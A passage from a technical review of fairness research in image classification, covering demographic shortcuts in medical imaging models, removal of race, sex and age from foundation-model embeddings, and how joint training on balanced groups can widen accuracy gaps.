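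Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using 25 values of λ with five random starts each. They then froze each model and trained a new linear layer to predict age from its features. They used the layer's average error to measure how much age information the model encoded, with a lower error indicating more. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, while guessing the average age every time gave an error of 13.6 years. The error for ordinary effusion classifiers was 11.9 years, so they encoded some age information without being trained to.

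The study measured unfairness with a version of separation that does not require age bands. One logistic curve modeled how the rate of correct detections changed with age among patients with effusion, and another how the rate of false alarms changed among those without it. The unfairness score, s, is the average size of the two slopes, and it is zero if neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. The odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of exp(10s) per decade, or about 22% when s is 0.02. Ordinary models for effusion and two other chest X-ray labels scored between 0.01 and 0.02.

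If an age shortcut causes the unfairness, the models that encode more information about age should be less fair. Brown and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models on each measure. They repeated the experiment on two altered training sets, which they made by dropping patients without changing the remaining images. For the "biased" set, they dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, which widened the age difference between the two classes. For the "balanced" set, they dropped patients so that the two classes roughly matched in age.

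| Task and attribute | Age difference between classes | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly and race | – | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The correlations for age (−0.668) and race (0.469) both mean that models with stronger encoding tended to be less fair. The signs differ because the experiments measured encoding differently. For age, the measure is the prediction error in years, so a higher number means less encoding. For race, it is the AUROC of a race prediction, so a higher number means more encoding.

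The comparison of the three effusion datasets is the best evidence in the study, because it varies both the encoding and the link between age and disease. Some models trained on the balanced and the biased data encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, but differed greatly in unfairness. It averaged 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) with the balanced data, where age and disease were not linked, and 0.0384 (47% per decade) with the biased data, where they were. Balancing the data did not reduce performance, with an average AUROC of 0.883 compared with 0.882 on the original data. On the biased data, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced performance.

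In the race experiment, models predicted cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from CheXpert X-rays of patients recorded as Black or white. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary classifier and just as accurate. Brown and colleagues treated race as a social construct with no causal role in the disease, so they did not need to decide how much a model could appropriately use it.

The acne experiment used photographs from American teledermatology clinics. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older people. Its unfairness was between 0.058 and 0.076, several times that of the ordinary effusion models. Changing the encoding of age did not systematically change the unfairness, even though all the usual warning signs of an age shortcut were present.

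Brown and colleagues suggest that such a gap may instead arise because some groups are smaller, because the condition looks different in some groups and is harder to classify there, or because some groups have worse labels or images. But the result does not rule out a shortcut. The correlation for acne (−0.177) is close to the one for effusion on the original data (−0.224), which they counted as a shortcut, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that an age shortcut was not the main cause of the acne gap.

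The method can show that a shortcut is present, but not how much of the unfairness it causes. It works only if changing λ varies the encoding over a wide range and each group has enough test patients to measure fairness reliably. If a disease and ageing have similar effects on an image, gradient reversal may remove signs of the disease along with signs of age.

### What happened at new hospitals

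Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the same question on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, to recognise four labels: no finding, effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The networks differed in training method, settings and the attribute the method was meant to protect (age, race, sex, or race and sex combined).

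They focused on errors that could delay treatment. For "no finding", this means calling a sick patient healthy, and for the other labels it means missing the disease. These error rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex.

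These correlations are stronger than most of those Brown and colleagues found, but they are weaker evidence about causes. The encoding varied because the training settings varied, and settings can affect both encoding and fairness without one causing the other. The experiments in which Yang and colleagues corrected for demographic shortcuts are more informative. With standard training, the rate at which cardiomegaly models missed cases differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods that gave more weight to badly served groups, or that removed demographic information from the features, closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

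The correction had drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. Among "no finding" models, smaller gaps in error rates between groups went with larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. Average precision was also worse in the fairer models.

The pattern was less uniform outside radiology. In photographs of skin, the gaps by age and sex were under 2 points, and most models, including those trained in the standard way, did well on both fairness and accuracy. In photographs of the retina, the rate at which models missed retinopathy (damage to the retina) differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by 3 points between women and men. Correction reduced the gaps here too, with little loss of AUROC.

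Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston chest X-ray models on five other image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but models that were fair in Boston were much less reliably fair elsewhere. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

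Moving a model to a new hospital can harm one group more than another, even if its error rates for the two groups were nearly equal at the original hospital. A "no finding" model trained at Stanford called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

Over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. We would expect this if shortcuts contribute to the gaps. A model can have equal error rates at one hospital because a shortcut happens to cancel out some other difference, and the error rates then become unequal when the link between group and disease changes. A model that encodes little about the group is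 less affected by such a change. However, the comparison is between average outcomes and does not show that a shortcut caused any particular gap.

Yang and colleagues add that minimizing a model's use of an attribute is not always best. Where sex or age directly causes disease, they say, the model's reliance on it should match the size of the true effect.

### Removing race and sex from foundation models

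The networks in both studies learned their features while training to detect a disease. Many newer systems instead start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Developers freeze this network and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for each image.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined chest X-ray foundation models on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. Their main test covered ten findings, 24 patient characteristics (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 other medical conditions) and six models that had not been pretrained on these images.

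The test removes one characteristic at a time from the embedding. The researchers use linear regression to predict each number in the embedding from the characteristic, then subtract the prediction. For sex, this amounts to removing the difference between the average embeddings of women and men. They then train a new linear classifier on what is left and record how far its AUROC falls.

| Characteristic | Encoding (AUROC) | Loss of AUROC after removal |
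|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing age caused a loss of 0.012. The size of the loss depended on how closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the data. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the characteristic. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in losses across all 1,440 combinations. Adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points.

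The differences between groups nevertheless remained. For each model and finding, Kim and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups, which averaged 0.069. Removing race from the six main models changed the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. In a separate test, removing age together with both heart conditions did not narrow the gaps by sex or age either.

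Some of the racial gap may not reflect a consistent disadvantage for any one group. Averaged over models and findings, the AUROC of the four groups ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. The difference between the best and worst of four groups is always positive, even if chance alone decides which group scores highest, and it grows when some groups are small. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how findings and labels are distributed between groups, and to this kind of random variation.

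Linear removal is also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the cleaned embeddings, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The five characteristics tested ranked in the same order with a nonlinear removal method, with sex and race last, so the ranking does not seem to depend on the linear method. But a more flexible disease classifier might use information that a linear one cannot.

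### Do the findings conflict?

Yang and colleagues found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute tracks its unfairness, while Kim and colleagues found that encoding is a poor guide to whether a model uses the attribute. The findings disagree partly because the studies varied different things. Yang and colleagues compared models for the same disease and attribute, so the link between disease and attribute stayed the same. Kim and colleagues compared attributes whose links with disease differed widely, and the strength of the link mattered far more than the encoding. Both patterns appear in Brown and colleagues' effusion experiment, where encoding went with unfairness within the biased data but had no detectable effect when the link was absent.

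The studies also measured unfairness differently. Brown, Yang and their colleagues compared error rates, which depend on the threshold for a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues tested removal by comparing the AUROC within each group, which depends only on how the model ranks that group's patients. A demographic shortcut can change error rates without changing these rankings.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size, and 56% of patients in A and 44% in B have a disease. Each scan gives a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The most accurate model adds 0.125 to the score of everyone in group A, subtracts 0.125 from the score of everyone in group B, and diagnoses the disease when the result is above zero.

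| | Ignoring the group | Using the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed in group A | 15.9% | 13.0% |
| Sick patients missed in group B | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| AUROC within each group | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| AUROC for all patients | 0.921 | 0.923 |

Adding the same number to every score in a group leaves the order of its patients unchanged, so measuring AUROC within the group cannot reveal the shortcut. Removing the group from this model would lower the overall AUROC by only 0.0016, about as much as removing race did in the study by Kim and colleagues, but it would close a six-point gap in missed disease.

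The example shows only that their test could have missed such a shortcut, not that their models had one. They reported differences of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates by age and race, much larger than the AUROC gaps, but their figures for the effect of removal are for AUROC.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, compared error rates before and after linearly removing age, sex and race together from the embeddings of two foundation models on CheXpert. They trained small neural networks on the resulting embeddings. With BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text, patients under 40 were wrongly declared healthy 16.7 points more often than the largest age group before removal and 5.4 points more often after. With RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, this gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

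This supports the view that the choice of measure matters, at least for age. The evidence on race is weaker. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. For patients aged 80 and over, removal with BiomedCLIP reversed the gap, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. Askari and Golnari based these results on only three runs. They also used a different dataset from Kim and colleagues and a nonlinear classifier, so the two studies differ in more than the measure.

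The studies mostly measure different things. Kim and colleagues showed that sex and race add almost nothing to a linear classifier's ability to rank patients. It is still unknown whether these attributes also shift error rates in the same models.

### Separating a shortcut from shared biology

When removing age lowers a model's performance, the model may have been using a shortcut by treating older-looking patients as sick. Or the disease may change the image in the same way ageing does, so removing age also removes real signs of the disease. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

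Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposed a way to tell whether the performance lost by removing age and sex from an embedding comes from a shortcut or from shared biology. Sharma matches each patient who has the disease to a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, so age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. Sharma then trains a new classifier on these pairs and removes age and sex again. A loss caused by a shortcut should disappear, while one caused by shared biology should remain. Because removing any two directions from an embedding can slightly reduce performance, Sharma subtracts the loss caused by removing directions based on randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

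Removing age and sex from the full data lowered the AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and disease, which covered retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The largest loss was 0.090, for glaucoma in PAPILA, a small dataset whose healthy patients are younger than its sick ones. That loss disappeared after matching on age. In four other combinations, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on both age and sex, so a researcher who matched only on age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology.

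Sharma checked the method by adding an artificial overlap between disease and age to the embeddings. The method detected it but greatly understated its effect. One such overlap lowered AUROC by 0.125 on the full data but by only 0.007 after matching, because the classifier could recover most of the lost signal from other features. The method cannot reliably detect effects below about 0.005, and PAPILA provided only 79 pairs. The results are therefore good evidence that shortcuts contributed to the losses, but weaker evidence that shared biology played no part.

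Sharma's results are also a reason to be cautious about tests on frozen models. When Sharma fine-tuned a retinal foundation model on PAPILA, the model's AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Fine-tuning on a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and glaucoma raised the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15.

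### Which designs can identify a cause

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 shortcut-detection methods in one software toolkit and benchmarks 13 of them. In artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of the 13 reported one every time. The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 methods that could run on these data had to agree. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable methods, only three to five of the remaining ten did.

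Agreement between methods does not show that a shortcut causes unfairness. The toolkit defines a shortcut as information about a sensitive attribute that remains in the embedding among patients with the same label. This definition covers only whether the attribute is encoded, so the balanced effusion models of Brown and colleagues could contain a shortcut by this definition and still be almost perfectly fair. The toolkit can help researchers decide which attributes to investigate, but it cannot explain a fairness gap.

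Comparing image regions has a similar weakness. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same team concluded that Alzheimer's classifiers for brain scans used sex and race as shortcuts, because the regions that mattered for predicting the disease aligned with those that mattered for predicting these attributes. But the regions could also align if the disease affects tissue that differs between the groups.

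Brown and colleagues used the strongest design so far for identifying a shortcut as the cause of a gap in error rates. For effusion, they retrained the same network on data in which the link between attribute and disease was stronger, weaker or absent, and within each version they varied how strongly the network encoded the attribute. If the gap grows with encoding only where the link exists, a shortcut is the most plausible explanation. Matching test patients on age and disease rates helps to exclude differences that come from the test set.

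If researchers can't retrain the whole network, removing the attribute from the embeddings is a reasonable substitute, provided they measure error rates at the threshold doctors would use. They can then use matched pairs to help determine whether they removed a shortcut or real signs of disease. All of these designs require data in which the attribute is recorded. Neither of Sharma's retinal datasets includes ethnicity, so the study could not test whether the glaucoma models used it.

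## Unequal accuracy when the groups are balanced

Bell and Sagun found that a classifier can be less accurate for one of two groups even when the groups are the same size and have the same mix of labels. The accuracy gap was often wider when one network trained on both groups than when a separate network trained on each. They call the gap "difficulty disparity" and its widening "difficulty amplification".

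### Measuring amplification

The measurement takes two rounds of training. For groups A and B of equal size, researchers first train one model on A alone and another on B alone. The difference between their test accuracies is the estimated gap:

d̃ = acc(A, model trained on A) − acc(B, model trained on B)

They then train the same kind of model on both groups together, which gives the observed gap:

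d = acc(A, model trained on A and B) − acc(B, model trained on A and B)

The amplification factor is the ratio of the two, k = d/d̃. Joint training widens the gap when k is above 1 and narrows it when k is between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example:

| Test accuracy | Easy group | Hard group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| Joint model | 91% | 81% | 10 points |

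The amplification factor is 10/8 = 1.25. Joint training costs the easy group one point and the hard group three.

The factor k depends only on the gaps in accuracy between the groups, so it can't show whether amplification favours the easy group at the expense of the hard one, as Bell and Sagun describe it. If the joint model had reached 96% and 86%, k would still be 1.25, but both groups would be better off. This could easily happen, because the joint model trains on twice as many examples as either separate model.

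The ratio is also unstable when the estimated gap is small. If separate models score 90.0% and 89.5%, and the joint model scores 90.0% and 89.0%, then k is 2, although the gap has grown by only half a percentage point.

### How this differs from a shortcut

Group membership does not help predict the label in Bell and Sagun's balanced data, so it cannot serve as a shortcut. The unequal accuracy therefore differs from the bias amplification that Hall and colleagues studied, which occurs only when group and label are linked.

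Bell and Sagun attribute the widening gap to simplicity bias acting on groups of examples instead of on competing features. They illustrate this with circles and triangles scattered over a plane. A straight line separates the two shapes in the upper half of the plane, but the boundary has to bend in the lower half. A single network classifying both halves fits the straight part of the boundary well and the bent part badly, even though each half has the same number of points.

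Balancing does not rule out every shortcut, however. Some other feature could predict the label in one group and mislead in the other.

### Difficulty depends on the model

If some groups were simply harder than others, a developer could find them by inspecting the data. Bell and Sagun tested this by measuring how accurately a ResNet-18 told apart each pair of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. It distinguished flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly, but was much worse at distinguishing insects from other invertebrates.

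They then ranked the pairs by difficulty for several other models. These included a support vector machine (an older method without a neural network), plain feed-forward networks, image networks of various depths, and simple classifiers on top of large pretrained networks. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. All the correlations were positive, so part of the difficulty is common to all the models. But some were low, such as the correlation between the support vector machine and a classifier built on a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images.

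Bell and Sagun also tried to predict difficulty from the images alone, using the angle between the average images of two categories. This explained only about 6% of the variation (R² = 0.058). For many pairs, a larger difference between the average images was even associated with lower accuracy. An average of raw pixels is a crude summary, so a better measure might predict difficulty better.

Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, put more weight on the data. They note that measures of how hard an image is, such as how often a network forgets it during training, often agree closely across architectures. The two views are compatible if networks of similar design mostly agree and very different methods do not.

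### Amplification on CIFAR-100

Bell and Sagun created two balanced groups of unequal difficulty by joining two pairs of categories into one task. In their main example, the easy group contained aquatic mammals and flowers, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to give one label to aquatic and medium-sized mammals, and the other to flowers and carnivores.

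The ResNet-18 learned the easy group's training images sooner but eventually classified all the training images in both groups correctly. On test images, accuracy remained much lower for the hard group, and the gap was wider than expected from separate training. In this task, joint training lowered average accuracy compared with separate training, even though the joint model had twice as much data. When Bell and Sagun repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing and handwritten letters, the gap widened for both, but only slightly for letters.

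These groups could still contain a hidden shortcut. A blue background, for example, could help separate aquatic mammals from flowers. A network that learned to associate blue with the label for aquatic mammals would tend to misclassify a bear standing in a river, because carnivores have the other label. The cue would raise accuracy on the easy group and lower it on the hard one, even though each group has equal numbers of both labels.

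Bell and Sagun next sampled 30 such tasks and estimated k as the slope in a linear regression of the observed gap on the estimated gap. This avoids dividing by small gaps in individual tasks. The regression also controlled for how easily the network could separate categories across the two groups, such as flowers from medium-sized mammals. That control should remove some, but not necessarily all, of the effect of cues such as a blue background.

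For ResNet-18, k was 1.19 ± 0.12, and for LeNet, a much smaller and older image network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04. If these uncertainties are standard errors, as in Bell and Sagun's plots of k, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.95 to 1.43 for ResNet-18 and 0.76 to 0.92 for LeNet. Only LeNet's interval excludes 1. The evidence that ResNet-18 widened the gap is therefore weaker than the evidence that LeNet narrowed it. It is also weaker than the evidence that the two networks differ.

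Across all the models, k tended to rise with average test accuracy, so choosing a model for its accuracy could mean choosing one that amplifies the gap more. But the simpler models were poor at the task overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that they may have reduced the gap because they performed badly on both groups. A value of k below 1 does not necessarily benefit either group.

### Training choices that change the factor

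Bell and Sagun also varied the design and training of the ResNet-18:

| Change | Effect on k |
|---|---|
| Wider network | Fell quickly to almost 1 |
| Longer training | Peaked at about 1.2 early on, then levelled off just above 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | Almost none |
| Gradient penalty | Fell below 1 at every setting |

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group only when most examples fitted a shortcut. When they balanced the data, large models did best. Bell and Sagun's groups are more like the balanced data, so the result for width does not contradict the earlier finding.

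The training-time result means that early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting, can leave a wider gap than training to the end. It also makes the size of the effect less certain, because a final value just above 1 is within the uncertainty of 1.19 but represents much less amplification.

Bell and Sagun had expected weight decay to increase amplification by favouring simpler functions. The gradient penalty was meant to do the opposite. It changes the loss L to

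L + 10·(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − C)²

where ∇ₓf(x) measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the image. A small C encourages simple functions that change slowly, and a large C encourages more complex ones.

They suggest that the penalty may counterbalance simplicity bias. If that were the whole explanation, a small C should have increased k, since it makes the function simpler, but k fell below 1 for all the values they tried. The penalty affects the gap in these tasks, but the experiment does not show that it does so by making the network's functions more complex.

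### Faces and household photographs

FairFace is a collection of 97,698 face photographs designed to be roughly balanced by race and gender. Paid annotators judged each person's age, gender and race from the picture. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to sort the faces into nine age bands. They gave the seven racial groups equal numbers of images and the same distribution of ages.

The joint model was least accurate on faces annotated as Black. In all but one comparison, the accuracy gap between this group and another was wider than the gap estimated from separate training. When Bell and Sagun used faces annotated as white as the reference group, every observed gap was smaller than estimated. Joint training therefore does not widen every gap, and Bell and Sagun have no rule for predicting which ones it widens.

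The joint model trained on seven times as many images as each separate model, so its accuracy may have risen for every group, but more for some than for others. The widened gaps show that accuracy on faces annotated as Black was lower relative to most other groups than expected, but not that training on those faces alone would have made the network more accurate on them.

Balancing age and race also leaves other differences between groups. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counted the images in FairFace's training set by race, age and gender together. The counts ranged from 22 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 to 2,972 of white women in their twenties. Bell and Sagun ignored the gender annotations, so signs of gender could have predicted age differently in different racial groups.

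Lighting and image quality could also differ between groups. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) describes an earlier face dataset whose makers balanced it for head pose, quality and brightness. The paper argues that images from the same demographic group do not all contribute equally to a model's accuracy on that group. Equal numbers of images may therefore give one group more useful training examples than another.

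The other case study used Dollar Street, a collection of 23,724 photographs of people and everyday objects in homes around the world. Bell and Sagun trained a small classifier to recognise 138 types of object, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The groups were quarters of the household income range.

The observed gaps between the poorest quarter and the others were consistently wider than the estimated ones. Joint training also widened the gap between the richest and poorest quarters, to the disadvantage of the poorest, but slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest quarter and the middle two.

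Dollar Street is weaker evidence than FairFace because its income groups did not have the same mix of labels. Some objects had too few photographs at some income levels to match the groups. A model trained on one income group learns how common each object is in that group, while a joint model learns the average across all four. If the poorest homes differ most from that average, joint training could reduce accuracy most for them even if the model has no preference for easy groups. A model could also use signs of household income as a shortcut to predict the object's label.

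Pretraining may also contribute, since ImageNet under-represents many parts of the world. Bell and Sagun argue that this could explain a gap between income groups but not its amplification, because the separate and joint models started from the same features. This does not necessarily follow, because poor features for one group could also affect how much that group gains or loses from joint training.

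### Giving the harder group more data

Bell and Sagun had discarded many FairFace images to equalise the groups. To test whether more data would help, they put back all the images annotated as Black, which made that group about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. The accuracy gap between that group and every other group shrank.

In a separate test, they kept the balanced dataset but made images annotated as Black twice as likely to be drawn at each training step. This also narrowed the gaps, but by less. Drawing the same photographs more often gives them more weight but, unlike adding new ones, doesn't add variety.

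These results show that equal group sizes need not produce the most equal accuracy. The original gap could still have come from either difficulty or a hidden shortcut, because more examples could help with either. Bell and Sagun added the whole set of extra images, which also disturbed the match in ages.

Pukowski and Osmani found less benefit from repetition. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, randomly duplicating images from difficult classes barely changed the gaps between classes. Adding new images generated by a diffusion model reduced the gaps substantially, and the reduction was nearly twice as large when they chose the hardest generated images instead of random ones.

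### A theory based on ridge regression

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues used a model simple enough for exact calculation to work out when joint training widens the gap between groups. Bell and Sagun are two of the paper's four authors, so it is not an independent test of their findings.

The model predicts a number instead of a class. For a person in group s, the features x follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the target is

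y = x·w_s + noise

Here w_s is the group's true rule. The groups can differ in this rule, how widely their features vary, the amount of noise and size. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², on large weights.

The error R_s(f) is the average squared difference between the prediction f(x) and the noiseless target x·w_s in group s. If f is the joint model and f₁ and f₂ are the separate ones, the amplification factor becomes

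k = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

This version measures error instead of accuracy. Because it ignores signs, it also doesn't reveal whether joint training has changed which group does worse.

One can see how joint training creates a gap by imagining unlimited data and no penalty. Suppose the groups are equally large, group 1's features have a variance of 2 and group 2's a variance of 1, and the squared distance between their true rules is 1. Each separate model learns its group's rule exactly, so both errors are zero. The joint model must compromise, and the best compromise is

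w = (2w₁ + w₂)/3

The joint model lies closer to group 1's rule because group 1's features vary more, so departing from that rule produces larger errors. The joint model's error is 2 × 1/9 = 0.22 for group 1 and 1 × 4/9 = 0.44 for group 2. The separate models had no gap in error between the groups, but the joint model has a gap of 0.22, so k is infinite.

Subramonian and colleagues used these variances in their calculations for plain ridge regression, with equal noise and almost no penalty. They found that k was above 1 at every ratio of features to training examples they examined, and especially high when there were far fewer features than examples or the same number of each.

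Their formulas show that much of this comes from a tiny denominator. Let r be the number of features divided by the number of examples in one group. When r is below 1 and the penalty approaches zero, a separate model's error is

σ²·r/(1 − r)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The variance of the features does not appear. With 100 features, 200 examples per group and σ² = 1, both separate models have an error of 1. Neither group is harder by Bell and Sagun's own measure, so joint training is creating a gap instead of amplifying one. The gap also arises because the groups follow different rules, which is a different cause from a preference for simple patterns.

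### The effect of model size

Plain ridge regression has one weight per feature, so its size cannot be changed without changing the data. Subramonian and colleagues therefore first mixed the features at random into m new ones, then fitted m weights. The resulting model resembles a neural network with one hidden layer of width m, but without the nonlinear functions of real networks.

The error of such a model can rise sharply when it has just enough parameters to fit every training example, because it then has to fit the noise exactly. In simulations with 400 examples, this happens at about 400 parameters for the joint model but 200 for the separate models, which each have half the data. When there are more features than examples, the estimated gap therefore peaks at 200 parameters, where k is below 1, and the observed gap peaks at 400, where k is above 1. Some of the changes in k come from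 this difference in training-set size.

When there are more features than examples, k stays above 1 even for very large models. The amplification is particularly strong when there are about as many features as examples. When there are fewer features than examples, the joint model's gap shrinks as the model grows but levels off above zero.

Subramonian and colleagues studied the penalty with three features for every four examples. A strong penalty kept k close to 1. As they weakened it, k generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and fell below 1 in those with fewer. When the two numbers were close, k first fell below 1 and then rose above it. They treated a penalty of 1/t as equivalent to training for time t, so the results suggest that some stopping times lead to less amplification than others.

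These predictions match the ResNet-18 experiments only partly:

| Change | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Theory for models with more parameters than examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | k peaks early, then falls to just above 1 | k starts near 1, rises and levels off |
| Stronger weight penalty | Almost no effect | k moves towards 1 |
| Larger model | k falls to almost 1 | k can stay above 1, depending on the number of features |

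The theory shows that amplification can occur with balanced groups and no planted shortcut, but it does not explain how training time and weight decay affected the real network. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify gaps by other mechanisms.

### When joint training narrows the gap

The theory also covers groups with different amounts of label noise. Subramonian and colleagues tested this by colouring handwritten digits red or green at random and training a small image network to tell low digits from high ones. In the training data, they reversed 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% for green ones.

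The separate models differed considerably in accuracy because the green model learned from poor labels. The joint model was almost equally accurate on both colours. A given shape is the same digit in either colour, so what the joint model learned from the cleaner red examples also helped it classify the green ones.

Noise can have the opposite effect when the groups depend on different features. For one extreme case of this kind, Subramonian and colleagues derived the approximation

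k = c/|c − 1|

where c is the noise variance in the group with the more complex pattern, divided by that in the other group. At c = 5, k is 1.25, so joint training widens the gap. At c = 1 the formula gives infinity, again because the separate models have equal errors.

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, studied similar questions for classification. Each group in their model is a cloud of points, and each point's label depends on which side of a straight boundary it falls. The groups can have different boundaries, and their clouds can differ in size, position and spread. A single-layer network, which can draw only one straight boundary, learns from both groups. They solved the model with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous and checked the results against simulations.

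Groups of equal size could still have unequal accuracy if one group's data points were more spread out than the other's. A compact group could have the higher accuracy when it made up only 10% of the data, because it needed fewer examples. The number of images of a group is therefore a poor measure of how well a dataset represents that group.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) gives a related result for a single linear model used for two groups. Data from either group can improve the model for both. But because the groups' features have different distributions, the same mistake in the model's weights can increase one group's expected error more than the other's.

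Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found that joint training often helps. When one group supplied 10% of the data, that group did better with joint training than with separate training, provided the two groups' boundaries were similar enough and the dataset was not too small. At intermediate dataset sizes, the larger group could benefit too. They call this "positive transfer". These results are a reason not to treat a high k as an argument for separate models, which might have a smaller accuracy gap but be less accurate for both groups.

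Joint and separate training are also not the only options. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained one network per group and added a penalty to the loss for differences between their weights:

(γ/2)·‖w_A − w_B‖²

The networks are independent when γ = 0 and become a single network as γ grows. In the artificial data, an intermediate value gave the smallest accuracy gap without reducing the larger group's accuracy. Preliminary tests on CelebA were also promising. The method requires group labels or a reasonable substitute.

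A general theory of these effects does not yet exist. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved results for more general models, including neural networks, but they assumed that one group contributes much less to the loss than the other. They describe a theory of bias amplification for any model as "largely open". *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proves that separate classifiers can beat a single one when easy and hard subgroups need different features. That advantage grows with the strength of a shortcut, so the result does not isolate the effect of difficulty either.

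### Evidence since 2025

Newer studies have found large accuracy gaps between classes on balanced data, but they provide less evidence of amplification. Pukowski and Osmani trained five ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have equal numbers of images in every class. On CIFAR-10, the networks recognised 89% of cats, compared with an average of 95% across all classes. On CIFAR-100, they recognised 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys.

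This confirms that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy, but here the groups are the classes. A classifier cannot learn to recognise boys from pictures of boys alone, so there is no separate model to compare with, which k requires. The gap may also depend on which other classes are present, since a boy is easier to confuse with a girl or a man than a motorcycle is with most other objects.

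*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) examined groups of people instead of classes. Its system detected voice disorders from recordings and performed poorly for the youngest and oldest speakers. In the training data, young speakers were mostly healthy and older ones mostly had a disorder, so the system could have been using age as a shortcut. The researchers retrained it on batches with equal numbers of healthy and affected speakers from every age and gender group, but performance did not improve significantly. This suggests that the link between age and diagnosis was not an important cause of the poor performance. The study did not compare joint with separate training, and balancing the batches did not add new speakers to the small groups.

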